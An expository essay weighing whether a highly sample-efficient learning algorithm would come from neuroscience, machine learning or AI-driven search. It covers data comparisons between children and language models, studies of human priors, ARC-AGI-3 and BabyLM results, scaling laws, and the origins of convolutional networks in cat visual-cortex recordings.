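# Whether a highly sample-efficient learning algorithm would come from neuroscience or from machine learning

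## The question and the terms it needs

A child learns its first language within a few years from the talk of people nearby. A large language model, an AI system that learns by predicting the next word of a text, needs a large share of the text on the internet to become fluent. Some researchers take this gap as evidence that a much better learning algorithm exists but has not been found. (A learning algorithm is the procedure by which a person, an animal or a program changes with experience.) If they are right, the question is whether the algorithm is most likely to come from neuroscience, the study of brains; from machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds programs that learn; or from AI systems that search for it.

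### Efficiency, priors and kinds of learning

The child and the model differ in *sample efficiency*, which is how little experience or data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If one person drives safely after twenty lessons and another needs sixty, the first is more sample-efficient. *Compute efficiency* is how little calculation a learner needs to reach that level. A method can improve sample efficiency while reducing compute efficiency. A piano student who takes one lesson and goes over it in her head for a month uses little teaching and a great deal of thought, and a program can likewise learn more from each example by doing more arithmetic on it. Energy use is a poor measure of either quantity. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) compare the roughly 50 gigawatt-hours used to train a leading language model with the 20 watts on which a brain runs,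 but they attribute much of the difference to computer chips, which use more energy moving data around than calculating with it.

A *prior* is what a learner already assumes or knows before it meets a new task. A guitarist can pick up the ukulele in an afternoon because most of the skill carries over. Priors make it hard to compare how efficiently people and machines learn. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) point out in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* that animals have most of the skills they need at birth, or can learn them from limited experience, thanks to evolution. A child's fast learning could therefore come from a better algorithm, better priors or both, and we cannot tell which by counting the examples the child needs.

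*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is learning by trial and error from rewards. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting will sit more often. Some RL programs learn only which actions lead to reward in each situation, while others also learn a *world model*, which predicts what their surroundings will do next. People have something similar, which lets a driver who knows a town work out a detour before leaving the house. In *model-based RL*, the program uses its world model to plan or practise. This reduces the real experience it needs but takes more computation.

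*Continual learning* means learning new things after the initial training without losing old skills or the ability to learn. Zador and colleagues' 2026 paper gives the example of a physician, who improves with every patient, whereas most AI systems stop learning once released.

The *cortex* is the large, folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which people use when they recognise a face or plan a holiday. Many researchers think it runs one general learning algorithm. A *connectome* is a map of which neurons connect to which. Like the wiring diagram of a house, it shows the connections but not the purpose they serve. Neuroscientists have mapped the whole brain of the fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other.

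### The cortex as proof that an algorithm exists

In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Steven Byrnes argues unusually explicitly that a powerful and fairly simple algorithm remains undiscovered. Byrnes, a physicist by training, studies brain algorithms and AI safety at the nonprofit Astera. His subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can carry out a long project without human help, such as founding a company and building it into a large business. He doubts that language models will ever be able to do this, but he reasons that some algorithm can, because humans do.

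Byrnes describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He thinks the whole cortex runs more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts in a random state and learns from whatever input it gets. Even if that is wrong, he argues, the design of the whole brain has to fit into the genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to add to it after the human and chimpanzee lines split. Yet people with that same design, unmodified, later invented farming, science and rockets, which have little to do with life on the savannah. The brain must therefore contain something compact and very general that makes this possible. Nobody knows what it is. There are dozens of contradictory theories of what the six layers do, and Byrnes dismisses the simulations behind them as toys.

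The uniform cortex is a hypothesis. In the interview *Adam Marblestone*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the idea of a universal cortical algorithm with the researcher Adam Marblestone, who replied that this is a huge question and "we don't know". The genome argument is stronger, but it has a limit. A small genome restricts how much evolution can have encoded, but what it encoded could be a set of priors rather than a learning algorithm. Zador and colleagues stress in their 2026 paper that development lays out brain areas, connection patterns and useful features such as edge detectors before any particular task comes along.

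Byrnes also guesses that human-level AGI would run on something like one consumer gaming GPU (the graphics chip in a home computer), and that the same chip could train it from scratch. Training would then take a thousandth of the compute that developers were putting into language models in 2022. His guess rests on estimates of which calculations the brain performs. A child who learns to talk from little speech demonstrates sample efficiency, but the claim about compute does not follow from that, because the child's brain might do an enormous amount of calculation on every sentence it hears.

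Byrnes says that some ideas are simple in hindsight but still take a long time to find. This is his answer to the objection that, given the money at stake, somebody would already have found a highly sample-efficient learning algorithm. He concedes that very profitable inventions seldom go undiscovered for years, but cites exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still open in mid-2025 despite a million-dollar prize.

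Byrnes works on how to make the resulting AI safe, and for that purpose he does not care whether researchers copy the brain's tricks or reinvent them independently, because the safety problem is the same either way. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he placed the bottleneck on the path to AGI with researchers who play with toy models and share papers and code on arXiv and GitHub. That description fits both machine-learning researchers with unfashionable ideas and theorists who simulate small pieces of cortex, so it leaves open which field the algorithm would come from.

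### Three routes

On the *reverse-engineering route*, researchers work out the new algorithm from measurements of the brain. In *NeuroAI*, a 2024 essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this the most direct path to machines that behave intelligently. The American intelligence research agency IARPA had a similar hope when it launched MICrONS, a project that recorded the wiring and activity of a piece of mouse brain to inspire better AI algorithms.

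Maps of the brain's wiring may be a weak tool for finding its learning algorithm. Byrnes argued in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) that a map of an adult cortex mostly records what the animal has already learned and gives only indirect evidence about how it learned. In The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano points out that engineers have access to every connection in ChatGPT, yet this has not given them a quick or deep understanding of how it works. Neuroscience might still help at a later stage. Byrnes expects that once people understand the brain's method in broad outline, some 100,000 existing papers will quickly supply the details, so machine learning could provide the outline and neuroscience the rest.

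On the *machine-learning route*, engineers find the algorithm by working on learning problems. For example, an engineer who wants a program to read handwriting tries a change, keeps it if the error rate falls, and tries another. The engineer may have started with a vague idea about neurons, but the algorithm still belongs to this route if the engineer settled its design by checking the error rate rather than by measuring brain tissue.

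On the *machine-search route*, an AI system or an automated search finds the algorithm. In 2025, Byrnes did not expect this to happen. He thought language models would help researchers as search engines and software libraries do, but would not make the discoveries themselves, though he was not sure this mattered to his argument. Any such search also needs a way to score its candidates, which is difficult because nobody has an exact definition of "learns like a person", and testing a candidate means training it, possibly at great expense.

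### Telling where an algorithm came from

Real inventions mix these routes, so it helps to put three separate tests to each one.

Under the *priority test*, an algorithm comes from the field that had the idea first. The result depends on how neuroscience is defined. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), a review by four researchers at the AI company DeepMind, uses the word in its widest sense, which includes psychology. By that definition, a learning rule worked out by watching rats press levers counts as neuroscience even if nobody studied the rats' brains. This matters to anyone considering limits on brain mapping, because such limits would not affect the lever experiments.

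The *design test* is whether brain data determined a specific design choice, meaning that the builder had several options and chose one because of a measurement. The idea "use many simple connected units" is too general to pass.

The *timing test* is whether the algorithm would have appeared at about the same time without the brain research. The evidence can only be circumstantial, such as independent invention by people who were not thinking about brains, or a practical need that was already leading engineers to the same answer. This test can also detect an influence that the other tests miss. Hassabis and colleagues point out that when neuroscientists find a known algorithm at work in the brain, engineers have a reason to put more effort into it. That encouragement could lead to a working version sooner, even though the brain did not supply the idea.

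Attention, the mechanism at the centre of today's language models, shows how the tests can disagree. In 2026 Zador and colleagues credited neuroscience with the idea, since the cortex too must direct limited resources to the inputs that matter. They have a good case on priority, because Hassabis and colleagues cite work from the 1980s on selective visual attention in primates, and the transformer, the network design that made attention central, dates from 2017. The design test goes against them. Buonomano explains that a transformer's attention assigns a strength to the relationship between every pair of words in a sentence, which is not really what cognitive neuroscientists mean by the term. It also requires multiplying two sets of activity together, which is awkward for neurons. Zador and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 only that brains "loosely inspired" it. On timing, attention proved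 useful in machine translation, a problem that engineers were working on for its own sake, so they would probably have developed it without neuroscience, though it is hard to be sure.

### Whether neuroscience drives AI

The general case for neuroscience begins with the difficulty of finding an intelligent design. Hassabis and colleagues argue that the space of possible designs is vast, that very few of them would be generally intelligent, and that the human brain is the only proof that such a design exists, so it makes sense to study it closely. They want to use biology as a guide rather than a rule, and they care more about the brain's goals and algorithms than about its cells.

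Zador and colleagues went further in 2022, calling neuroscience an "essential driver" of progress in AI and asking governments for large investments in research that joins the two. They also answered a common objection from engineers, that nobody studies birds to build better planes. They replied that aviation pioneers did study birds, and that modern aircraft designers aren't trying to match what birds can do, such as landing gently on a branch, whereas AI researchers do want to match what humans and animals can do. The 2026 paper, which grew out of a workshop of about seventy people convened by the US National Science Foundation, makes the boldest claim, that each major leap in AI turned an insight from a specific finding about the brain into an algorithm.

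Both papers call for more funding and training in their authors' own field, which is a good reason to check the history case by case. The 2022 paper also weakens its own argument by acknowledging that the neuroscience findings that guide AI are often decades old, and that the two fields exchange ideas far less often than they used to.

Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, agrees that brains loosely inspired AI researchers but finds that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. Part of the argument is that neuroscientists have to interpret recordings from neurons, and they have usually borrowed the ideas for doing so from other fields, such as information theory from communications engineering and models of decision-making from statistics. On this view, a researcher who lacks the right computational idea will not see it in the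 brain.

Buonomano thinks AI may now have more to offer neuroscience than neuroscience has to offer AI. He recalls that about a decade ago, the way forward for speech and language seemed to be recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves as brain circuits do. Transformers, which have neither that feedback nor any internal sense of time, displaced them. He acknowledges that AI took earlier ideas from neuroscience, above all the idea that a network stores information in the strength of its connections, and he expects some borrowing to continue.

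Both sides of this dispute accept that brains inspired people, but they disagree about whether findings from the brain determined the algorithms and whether such findings will do so again. The answer matters in practice to Byrnes, who hopes that researchers will reverse-engineer the cortex later rather than sooner, to leave more time for work on AI safety. Holding back neuroscience can delay a better learning algorithm only to the extent that the algorithm would have come from neuroscience. If engineers or AI systems would have found it by the same date anyway, holding back neuroscience would not delay it.

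## Human learning: does a missing algorithm exist?

A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while companies train self-driving systems for years on billions of miles of data. A better learning algorithm in the brain could explain the difference, but the teenager also has 17 years of prior knowledge, a brain far larger than the system's neural network, and a great deal of data that nobody counts as driving practice. If these advantages account for the whole gap, neuroscientists and engineers may be looking for an algorithm that does not exist.

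### Counting the data

By the age of 12, a child has heard something like 100 million words. This is a generous round figure, since recordings of young children suggest that they hear a few million words a year from adults. Developers trained the leading openly available language models of 2024 and 2025 on 15 to 40 trillion tokens (word fragments), which is up to 400,000 tokens for every word the child heard.

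Children learn from what they see and touch as well as from words. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that the human senses take in about 10⁹ bits per second, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The eyes alone can take in this much, because each has about six million cones (the cells that detect colour), and each cone can transmit about 270 bits per second. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for 4 × 10⁸ seconds by about age 19, and has taken in 4 × 10¹⁷ bits. English text carries only about one bit per character, because its letters are so predictable, and a token is about four characters long. The model's 40 trillion tokens therefore hold about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the 19-year-old has received about 2,500 times as much data as the model.

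Zheng and Meister focus on a much lower figure, the roughly 10 bits per second at which people act. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, which is 10 characters, or 10 bits, a second. A champion who solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded first looked at it for 5.5 seconds. Specifying one of the cube's possible arrangements takes 65 bits, so the champion took in about 12 bits per second. At 10 bits per second, a person takes in only 4 × 10⁹ bits over 4 × 10⁸ waking seconds, and the model has received 40,000 times more data than that.

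Other measures fall in between. The optic nerve carries at most about 10⁸ bits per second, because the retina compresses the signal before sending it. Recordings from guinea-pig retinas suggest that the human eye sends closer to 10⁷ bits per second in ordinary viewing.

| What one counts | Person | Language model | Who gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard by age 12, or tokens read | 10⁸ words | 4 × 10¹³ tokens | Model, 400,000 times |
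| Capacity of the cones, to age 19 | 4 × 10¹⁷ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | Person, 2,500 times |
| Capacity of the optic nerve, to age 19 | 4 × 10¹⁶ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | Person, 250 times |
| Optic nerve in ordinary viewing, to age 19 | 4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | Person, 25 times |
| Information that guides behaviour, to age 19 | 4 × 10⁹ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | Model, 40,000 times |

None of these rows measures what a person learns from. The cone figure includes detail that the retina then discards. The behavioural figure leaves out everything that does not affect the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, illustrates this with typing, where pressing a different key counts as information and pressing the same key harder does not. A toddler who watches a cat for a minute may do nothing that counts as information but still learn about cats.

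Zheng and Meister doubt that the brain stores much of the rest. In one experiment they cite, researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, so that the animals saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. They calculate that even a brain that adapted perfectly would have learned only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. The calculation is right for that one statistic, but much of what children learn, such as how liquids pour or what a frown means, is more complicated than the range of angles at which edges appear.

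Byrnes has a better reason for thinking that the volume of sensory data matters little. He estimates that more than 99% of it is visual, yet people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that need the missing sense. If the other senses bring in 1% of the optic nerve's ordinary flow, a blind 19-year-old has received about 4 × 10¹³ bits, a quarter of what the training text holds. This shows that huge amounts of video are not what makes human learning fast, though it does not show that people could learn everything from words, since touch and conversation still teach a blind child about the same objects that others see.

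### What prior knowledge is worth

To measure how much people rely on what they already know, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, changed a simple game so that players could no longer use that knowledge. The player moves a figure over platforms and ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and takes it to a door. Nobody told the players the aim. For each version, the researchers recruited 120 new players online and gave them up to 30 minutes. The versions differed only in appearance or controls, while the layout and the shortest route stayed the same.

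| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead (the monster is a coin, the key is a spike) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is textured, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
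| Decoy blocks hide which blocks are objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues above are hidden together | 20 | 40 |

Tilting the game so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the time to about three minutes. Very general knowledge mattered most. Players who saw plain blocks no longer knew which one was the key, and only 42 of the 120 reached it before the door, but they could still guess that a block was worth visiting. With the decoys, players could not guess even that. When every visual cue was hidden, players moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average therefore probably understates the difficulty.

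To check whether the altered screens were simply harder to look at, Dubey and colleagues gave similarly altered versions of a smaller game to an RL program that started with no knowledge and earned extra reward for exploring. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces did not significantly affect its performance. But it needed about twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network is built on the assumption that they do.

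Prior knowledge clearly explains part of the human advantage, but a large gap remained even when players could not use some of it. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program about 4 million. With new textures, people needed 6,500 and the program about as many as before, so people were still some 600 times more efficient. But these players still knew that things fall and that the left key moves a figure left. When the researchers reversed gravity, scrambled the keys and hid the visual cues, they had great trouble finishing the game themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

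Some of this knowledge may be innate and some learned. Dubey and colleagues point out that the cues that mattered most in the game are the ones babies grasp earliest. Infants have a basic notion of an object at two months and start grouping things by similarity at three to five months, but they don't recognise individual objects quickly until around 18 months or later. An adult's apparent prior knowledge may therefore be the product of a very good learning algorithm operating in infancy.

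Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, took the opposite approach and built human-like knowledge into a program. Their agent, EMPA, assumes that a game consists of objects, that some of them move by themselves or chase others, that things happen when objects touch, and that a game ends when some kind of object runs out. It considers possible descriptions of the rules, more than 10³⁷ of them for a game with ten kinds of object, and scores each one by Bayes' rule:

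p(description | what happened) ∝ p(what happened | description) × p(description)

The researchers gave every description the same starting probability, so the only prior knowledge in this step is what the descriptions can express. EMPA then plans ways to bump into objects whose effects it does not know. It searches for winning moves by using the best description so far as a simulator.

The team compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games in which every object was a plain coloured block. Players counted as more efficient if they won more levels in fewer steps. EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games and did better than people on about two-thirds of them. A standard deep RL program was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. EMPA's knowledge was not enough by itself. When the team replaced its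 deliberate exploration with random moves, it failed badly at games that require a long chain of steps before any reward.

The result shows that fast learning in small worlds does not require an exotic learning rule, given the right concepts and a sensible way to explore. But the test suited EMPA unusually well. The program received a list of objects and positions instead of a picture, and the researchers wrote the games in the same language it used for its guesses. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in worlds that fit its assumptions less closely. EMPA's concepts came from research on how children think. By the priority test, they count as a success for neuroscience only if neuroscience includes psychology, and choosing them required no brain recordings.

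### Trained machines in unfamiliar games

Tsividis and colleagues also left open whether a machine could learn such concepts instead of receiving them from its builders. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games launched in March 2026, has provided a partial answer. A player sees a grid of coloured squares and gets no rules or stated goal. Chollet (2026), whose earlier ARC tests used static puzzles, designed the games to require only core knowledge, the basic ideas, such as those about objects, that psychologists attribute to infants. The score on each level depends on the ratio of the number of actions people need to the number the program needs. According to The Decoder, the formula squares this ratio, so a program that takes twice as many actions as people earns a quarter of the credit.

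When ARC-AGI-3 launched, people could solve every game, and the best AI system scored 0.37%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public, chosen without regard to skill at puzzles. ARC Prize originally used the second-best human player as the standard, but one unlucky early choice could then ruin a score, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

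These scores depend heavily on what the model is allowed to remember. Astra reached 99.9% with software that preserved its private reasoning from one move to the next. When it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%. In July, OpenAI had already tripled an earlier model's scores by preserving its reasoning and condensing long histories (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). A person who forgot their own thinking after each move would also do badly, so some of the original gap had little to do with learning algorithms. The models also improved. In December, under the stricter conditions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. Astra scored 100% when it kept its reasoning (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

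Like EMPA, the best systems write down the rules of each game and plan with them. Astra kept notes on objects, positions and rules in a shorthand it made up as it went along. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had existing models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened so far and use it to plan, without any retraining. Unlike EMPA, these models had learned their concepts from data.

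When a person and a modern language model each bring their existing knowledge to an ARC game, the model now learns from less experience. This removes one common reason for believing in a missing algorithm, that machines cannot learn a new task quickly. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, was pleased to see one build an explicit model of its world but said that nobody yet knows how robust this ability is (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game before bonuses. The model's knowledge came from trillions of words by people who already understood what objects and goals are, whereas a child has to acquire these ideas from far fewer words.

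### A child's share of text

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest, tests how well language models can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants may use at most 100 million words, and the organisers test the models on grammar and other language skills. In the first round, in 2023, the winning entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. They used a modified transformer, a design that came from ordinary machine-learning research. Many other entrants borrowed from child-rearing by giving their models simple text before difficult text, but this brought little improvement. In 2024, entries that used more computation tended to score higher, and no entry that learned from both pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline.

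BabyLM has not closed the gap, because its tests cover much less than a 12-year-old can do with language. It does show that part of the gap exists because engineers haven't tried very hard to close it. New text has been easy to get, and companies have usually added more of it instead of getting more out of each page. Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. In 2025 Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to ones it already had, then trained language models on the real and generated documents together. This produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times more real text would have brought. It also took extra computation, as do most methods that get more from each example.

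### The size of the brain

Brains may also need less data because they are large. A human brain has about 150 trillion synapses. The largest language models of 2026 have perhaps 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that play a similar role, though companies do not publish the figures and nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for a language model's error, L, given its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens it has read, D:

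L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here E is the error that remains however large N and D become, and A, B, α and β are constants. A larger N can make up for a smaller D. AI companies look for the cheapest combination of the two. An animal cannot live longer to get more data, so evolution would have favored a very large network to make up for limited experience.

The formula limits how much the brain's size can explain. When a model's size and training data are balanced to minimize compute, the size term A/Nᵅ and the data term B/Dᵝ are about equal. An infinitely large network would have no size term, so its data term could roughly double without raising the total error. With β at about 0.37, the corrected value Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, that network would need about a seventh as much text. A sevenfold saving is a small part of the 400,000-fold gap. The saving would be greater for a model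 trained on far more text than that balance requires, and nobody has tested the formula on networks with the brain's proportions. But if the formula is even roughly right, size cannot be the main explanation. A more sample-efficient algorithm would appear in the formula as a smaller B or a larger β.

Byrnes accepts that the size explanation is coherent but does not believe it. He points out that brains keep learning throughout life, plan with a model of the world, and contain circuits that look nothing like the layers of a transformer. These are good reasons to think the brain's algorithm is different, but they do not show how much more it learns from each example.

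### Practising in the head

People can also learn by thinking over past experiences, much as model-based RL programs such as EfficientZero and Dreamer practise inside their world models. Those who think the gap is mostly an illusion see the success of these programs as a sign that scaling up known methods could close much of the rest of it.

Byrnes replies that such programs need less real experience because they add a huge amount of imagined experience, and that a fair comparison with people should count both. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, played about 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and imagined the rest, Byrnes would still count all 40 million. People also need time to imagine things, and someone replaying yesterday's conversation pays little attention to their surroundings, so most waking thought replaces real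 experience instead of adding to it.

This objection holds for comparisons between people and machines, because a person's 4 × 10⁸ waking seconds have to cover both thinking and experience. It matters less to an engineer who has plenty of computing power but little data, and who can therefore count a program that practises in simulation as sample-efficient.

### Eighteen years of practice and then a car

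Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons with the vast experience of a self-driving fleet, since the teenager also has years of earlier experience. He therefore imagines a general learning program that spends 18 simulated years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then gets 30 hours in a real car with a little instruction. He says that no known algorithm would become a competent driver this way. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it already, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

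Limited memory might also have kept the companies from doing this. The computer in Tesla's current cars has 16 gigabytes, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters, and the brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses. A program that learned as a teenager does might not fit in the car. But this explains only why nobody sells such a system, since researchers could still run a much larger network in a data centre and have it drive a simulated car. A simulated childhood would be expensive, though, and few people have had a reason to pay for one, which weakens Byrnes's claim that somebody would have done it. His main point still holds, because nobody has demonstrated an algorithm that builds a teenager's general knowledge from a teenager's amount of experience.

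Evolution could still have given the teenager a head start that the program lacks. The genome's roughly 3 billion base pairs can hold at most 750 megabytes, which is far too little for what an adult knows but plenty for a few general concepts like EMPA's.

People who think most of the gap is an illusion concede that some ideas are missing, including how to train a world model that helps with new tasks and keeps learning from them. They expect these ideas to resemble methods engineers already use and to require more computation than today's systems. Byrnes expects a method that engineers have not yet found and that needs far less computation.

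## Convolutional networks and the visual cortex

A *convolutional neural network* recognises what is in a picture by passing small detectors, such as edge detectors, over every part of it. These networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and they learn from far fewer pictures than a network with no built-in assumptions about images. People who think neuroscience drives AI usually cite them first, ahead of temporal-difference learning, a method of learning from rewards. This is a good example, because researchers can trace the design to recordings from the brains of cats. But only some parts of the design came from the brain, and the parts that save the most data may not be among them.

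### From cats to zip codes

In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959), the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described how single cells in the visual cortex of 24 lightly anaesthetised cats responded to spots and slits of light. They studied 45 cells closely, for two to nine hours each. Light affected a cell only within one small region of the retina, the cell's *receptive field*. Light on some areas of the field made the cell fire more, and light on neighbouring areas made it fire less. One cell in effect detected vertical bars in one place. It fired strongly when a narrow vertical slit of light covered the middle of its field, but it did not respond to a horizontal slit or to a large spot that covered the whole field.

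Hubel and Wiesel suggested that such cells might feed into others that responded only to more complicated shapes. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), they developed this into a hierarchy in which *simple cells* detect a bar or edge in one place and feed *complex cells*, which keep responding if the bar moves a little.

Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, thought that physiological experiments alone would almost certainly not reveal how brains recognise patterns, so he tried to build a network that could recognise them. His first attempt, the cognitron, treated the same letter in two places as two different letters. In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) solved this problem with alternating layers of "S-cells" and "C-cells", modelled on simple and complex cells. Each S-cell detects one feature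 in one small area. Each C-cell responds if any of several neighbouring S-cells has found that feature, so the feature can move slightly without changing the C-cell's response. After three pairs of layers, each cell in the last layer receives input from the whole picture. Fukushima showed the network one drawing of each digit from 0 to 4, 20 times each in random positions, without labels. It developed a separate cell for each digit, which responded even when he moved or distorted the drawing. With all ten digits, the network worked only after careful adjustment.

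Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, used a similar design to read zip codes on American mail. They noted the resemblance to the neocognitron but trained their network by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. After about three days of training on 9,840 digits, the network misread 3.4% of 2,707 new ones. Rejecting the 5.7% of digits it classified least confidently lowered the error rate to 1%.

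### How convolution saves data

Suppose a row of six pixels has the values 0 0 0 1 1 1, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and a detector has two weights, −1 and +1. The detector multiplies each of the first two pixels by its weight and adds the results, which gives 0. It then moves along one pixel at a time, repeating the calculation until it reaches the end of the row. The five results are 0 0 1 0 0, and the 1 marks the edge between black and white. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, so does the 1. This sliding calculation is a *convolution*, and the results form a *feature map*. A convolutional network learns the weights from examples and uses the same ones at every position, which is called *weight sharing*.

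Le Cun and colleagues used pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in all. Each detector in their first layer covered a square of 5 by 5 pixels, so it had 25 weights, plus one constant that the network also learned. Such a square fits into the picture in 24 × 24 = 576 positions. With four detectors, the layer had 4 × 576 = 2,304 units, each of which calculated one result. The number of weights depends on how the designer connects these units to the picture:

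| Connections of the 2,304 units | Calculation | Weights to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit connects to every pixel | 2,304 × (784 + 1) | 1,808,640 |
| Each unit connects to its own 5 × 5 square, with its own weights | 2,304 × (25 + 1) | 59,904 |
| As above, but the 576 units of a map share their weights | 4 × (25 + 1) | 104 |

Connecting each unit to only a small square of the image, called *locality*, cuts the number of weights by a factor of 30, and weight sharing cuts it by a further factor of 576. A network with 1.8 million adjustable weights could fit 9,840 digits in a vast number of ways, most of which would fail on new digits. Weight sharing also lets the network learn the same 26 weights from 576 places in each image.

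Cutting the number of weights does not reduce the need for data proportionally. At the same conference in 1989, Martin and Pittman's *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits* described networks that read digits from bank cheques. Locality and weight sharing reduced one network from 62,210 adjustable parameters to 4,857, but improved its accuracy on new digits only slightly, and mostly when it had few training examples. The digits were already centred and scaled, so using the same detector at every position helped less. Martin and Pittman advised developers to focus on collecting more data.

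Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, worked out mathematically how much data each feature saves. In their artificial task, a picture consists of k patches with d numbers in each. One patch, chosen at random, contains either a pattern or its negative, the rest contain noise, and the network has to tell which of the two is present. Trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, a fully connected network needs at least about k²d examples. A local network needs between kd and k(k + d), and a convolutional network needs at most about k + d. If k and d are both 100, then ignoring constant factors, the fully connected network needs a million examples, the local one 10,000 to 20,000, and the convolutional one 200. The fully connected network has to learn where the patches are and learn the pattern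 separately in each. The local network has the patches built in but still has to learn the pattern 100 times, while the convolutional network learns it once.

Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, proved that in a simplified model with P positions, weight sharing makes learning exactly P times faster if the contents of different positions are unrelated. Real pictures are less favourable to weight sharing because neighbouring parts tend to look alike, and the advantage could shrink when the contents were correlated. When Mori and Weber tuned each network's learning rate to the length of its training, the network without weight sharing did better early on and the convolutional network did better later.

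### Which parts came from the brain

Convolutional networks pass the priority test because Hubel and Wiesel described local detectors and the hierarchy well before Fukushima built his network. They also pass the design test on locality and alternating layers, because Fukushima chose both to match the recordings. This is one of the clearest cases in AI of a brain experiment leading to an engineering decision.

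Weight sharing passes the design test less easily. *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021), a post on the neuroscience blog xcorr, suggests that weight sharing and parallel feature maps may be the defining features of modern convolutional networks, and traces both to Fukushima's neocognitron. But Fukushima introduced weight sharing as an assumption. He wrote that nobody knew whether real synapses stay identical in this way as they learn, and his only support was indirect evidence about how nerve connections regrow in fish and amphibians. He needed the assumption because the cognitron could not handle patterns that changed position.

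Gershman argues that this decisive assumption contradicted the recordings from the start. In a convolutional network, the receptive fields in a map are exact copies of one another in different places. But in 1959, Hubel and Wiesel found fields that ranged from about 4 to 10 degrees across (a little finger at arm's length covers about one degree). Some had a long, narrow centre with areas of the opposite type on both sides, and others had just two areas side by side. Nine of the 45 cells responded to either eye, and the rest to only one. In a 1974 paper that Fukushima did not cite, Hubel and Wiesel also reported that receptive fields get larger away from the centre of gaze.

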